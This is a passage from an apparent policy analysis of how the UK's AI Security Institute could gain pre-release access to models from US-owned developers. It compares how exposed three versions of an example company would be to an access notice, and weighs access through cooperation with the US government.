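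An access notice might also seem less threatening than the notice to Apple. AISI would be looking for faults that the developer wants to fix, and its testers would not see customers' private files. But a compulsory test could provoke a stronger reaction from the White House than the voluntary ones did, especially if it came during trade talks.

### How exposed the example company would be

Suppose an AI statute clearly covers the Delaware parent, officials serve a valid notice and the parent refuses. The table compares the example company, which has both a London subsidiary and British customers, with two less exposed versions of it.

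| Version of the company | What the UK could seize | What else the UK could do | Pressure to comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK subsidiary and British revenue | Shares in the subsidiary, unpaid British invoices, and any UK bank accounts of the parent | Cut off British sales, and pursue managers in London if the statute made them liable | High |
| British revenue only | Unpaid British invoices | Cut off British sales | Depends on the size of those sales |
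| Neither | Nothing | Block a website that few British people use | Almost none |

The first version would probably comply, or challenge the notice in London as Meta did, because losing its researchers there or having its managers avoid Britain would do it too much harm. But it is also the version most likely to be a large company with political allies in Washington, so ministers might hesitate to use the powers that would hurt it most.

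For the second version, the size of the fine hardly matters. The parent could ignore a fine of 10% of its worldwide revenue, because the UK could collect only what British customers still owed. Its main loss would be future sales in Britain. It would have a strong reason to give AISI an account on the new model if those sales were worth £500 million a year, but it might leave if they were worth £500,000. 4chan was in this position, since it promoted its British audience to advertisers, and it refused.

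The third version could safely ignore the notice. A Chinese developer with no British customers would be in this position, as would an American start-up that had trained a powerful model but not yet sold anything. A UK notice might still embarrass such a company, or discourage British businesses from buying from it later, but neither effect would give AISI access to the model before release.

### Asking the US government instead

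Ministers could try to get access through the US government, which has far more influence over the Delaware parent than any British regulator and whose agencies have been reviewing new models. AISI might test a model alongside those agencies or receive their results. A joint test would avoid most of the problems with serving and enforcing a notice, and the developer would not have to choose between two governments.

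In return, Britain can offer the work of AISI, which has a large team of specialists. The vulnerabilities AISI finds in an American model are also useful to American agencies. It could promise to share its findings with those agencies first, which might address the concern about securing US systems before partners receive a model.

This approach is limited because the US government can refuse or change its mind. It did both within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, and AISI had no legal right to fall back on. American agencies may also want to test for different dangers, or withhold results they consider sensitive. If they finished their review the day before a release, AISI would get the model too late to do much.

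A formal agreement would make access more dependable. The UK-US Data Access Agreement is a partial precedent, but it forbids Britain from targeting American companies, which an agreement on model testing would have to allow. The United States would probably ask for the same rights over models developed in Britain, but those rights would matter mainly for Google DeepMind, which already has an American parent. Britain would therefore have little to offer in return except AISI's expertise.

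Cooperation with Washington would not cover Chinese developers. For American ones, it could work alongside a British statute. Ministers could agree on the terms of testing with the US government and keep access notices for developers that refused testing even when Washington had no objection to it. Those developers could not expect diplomatic help, so the threat to their British sales would be much more credible.
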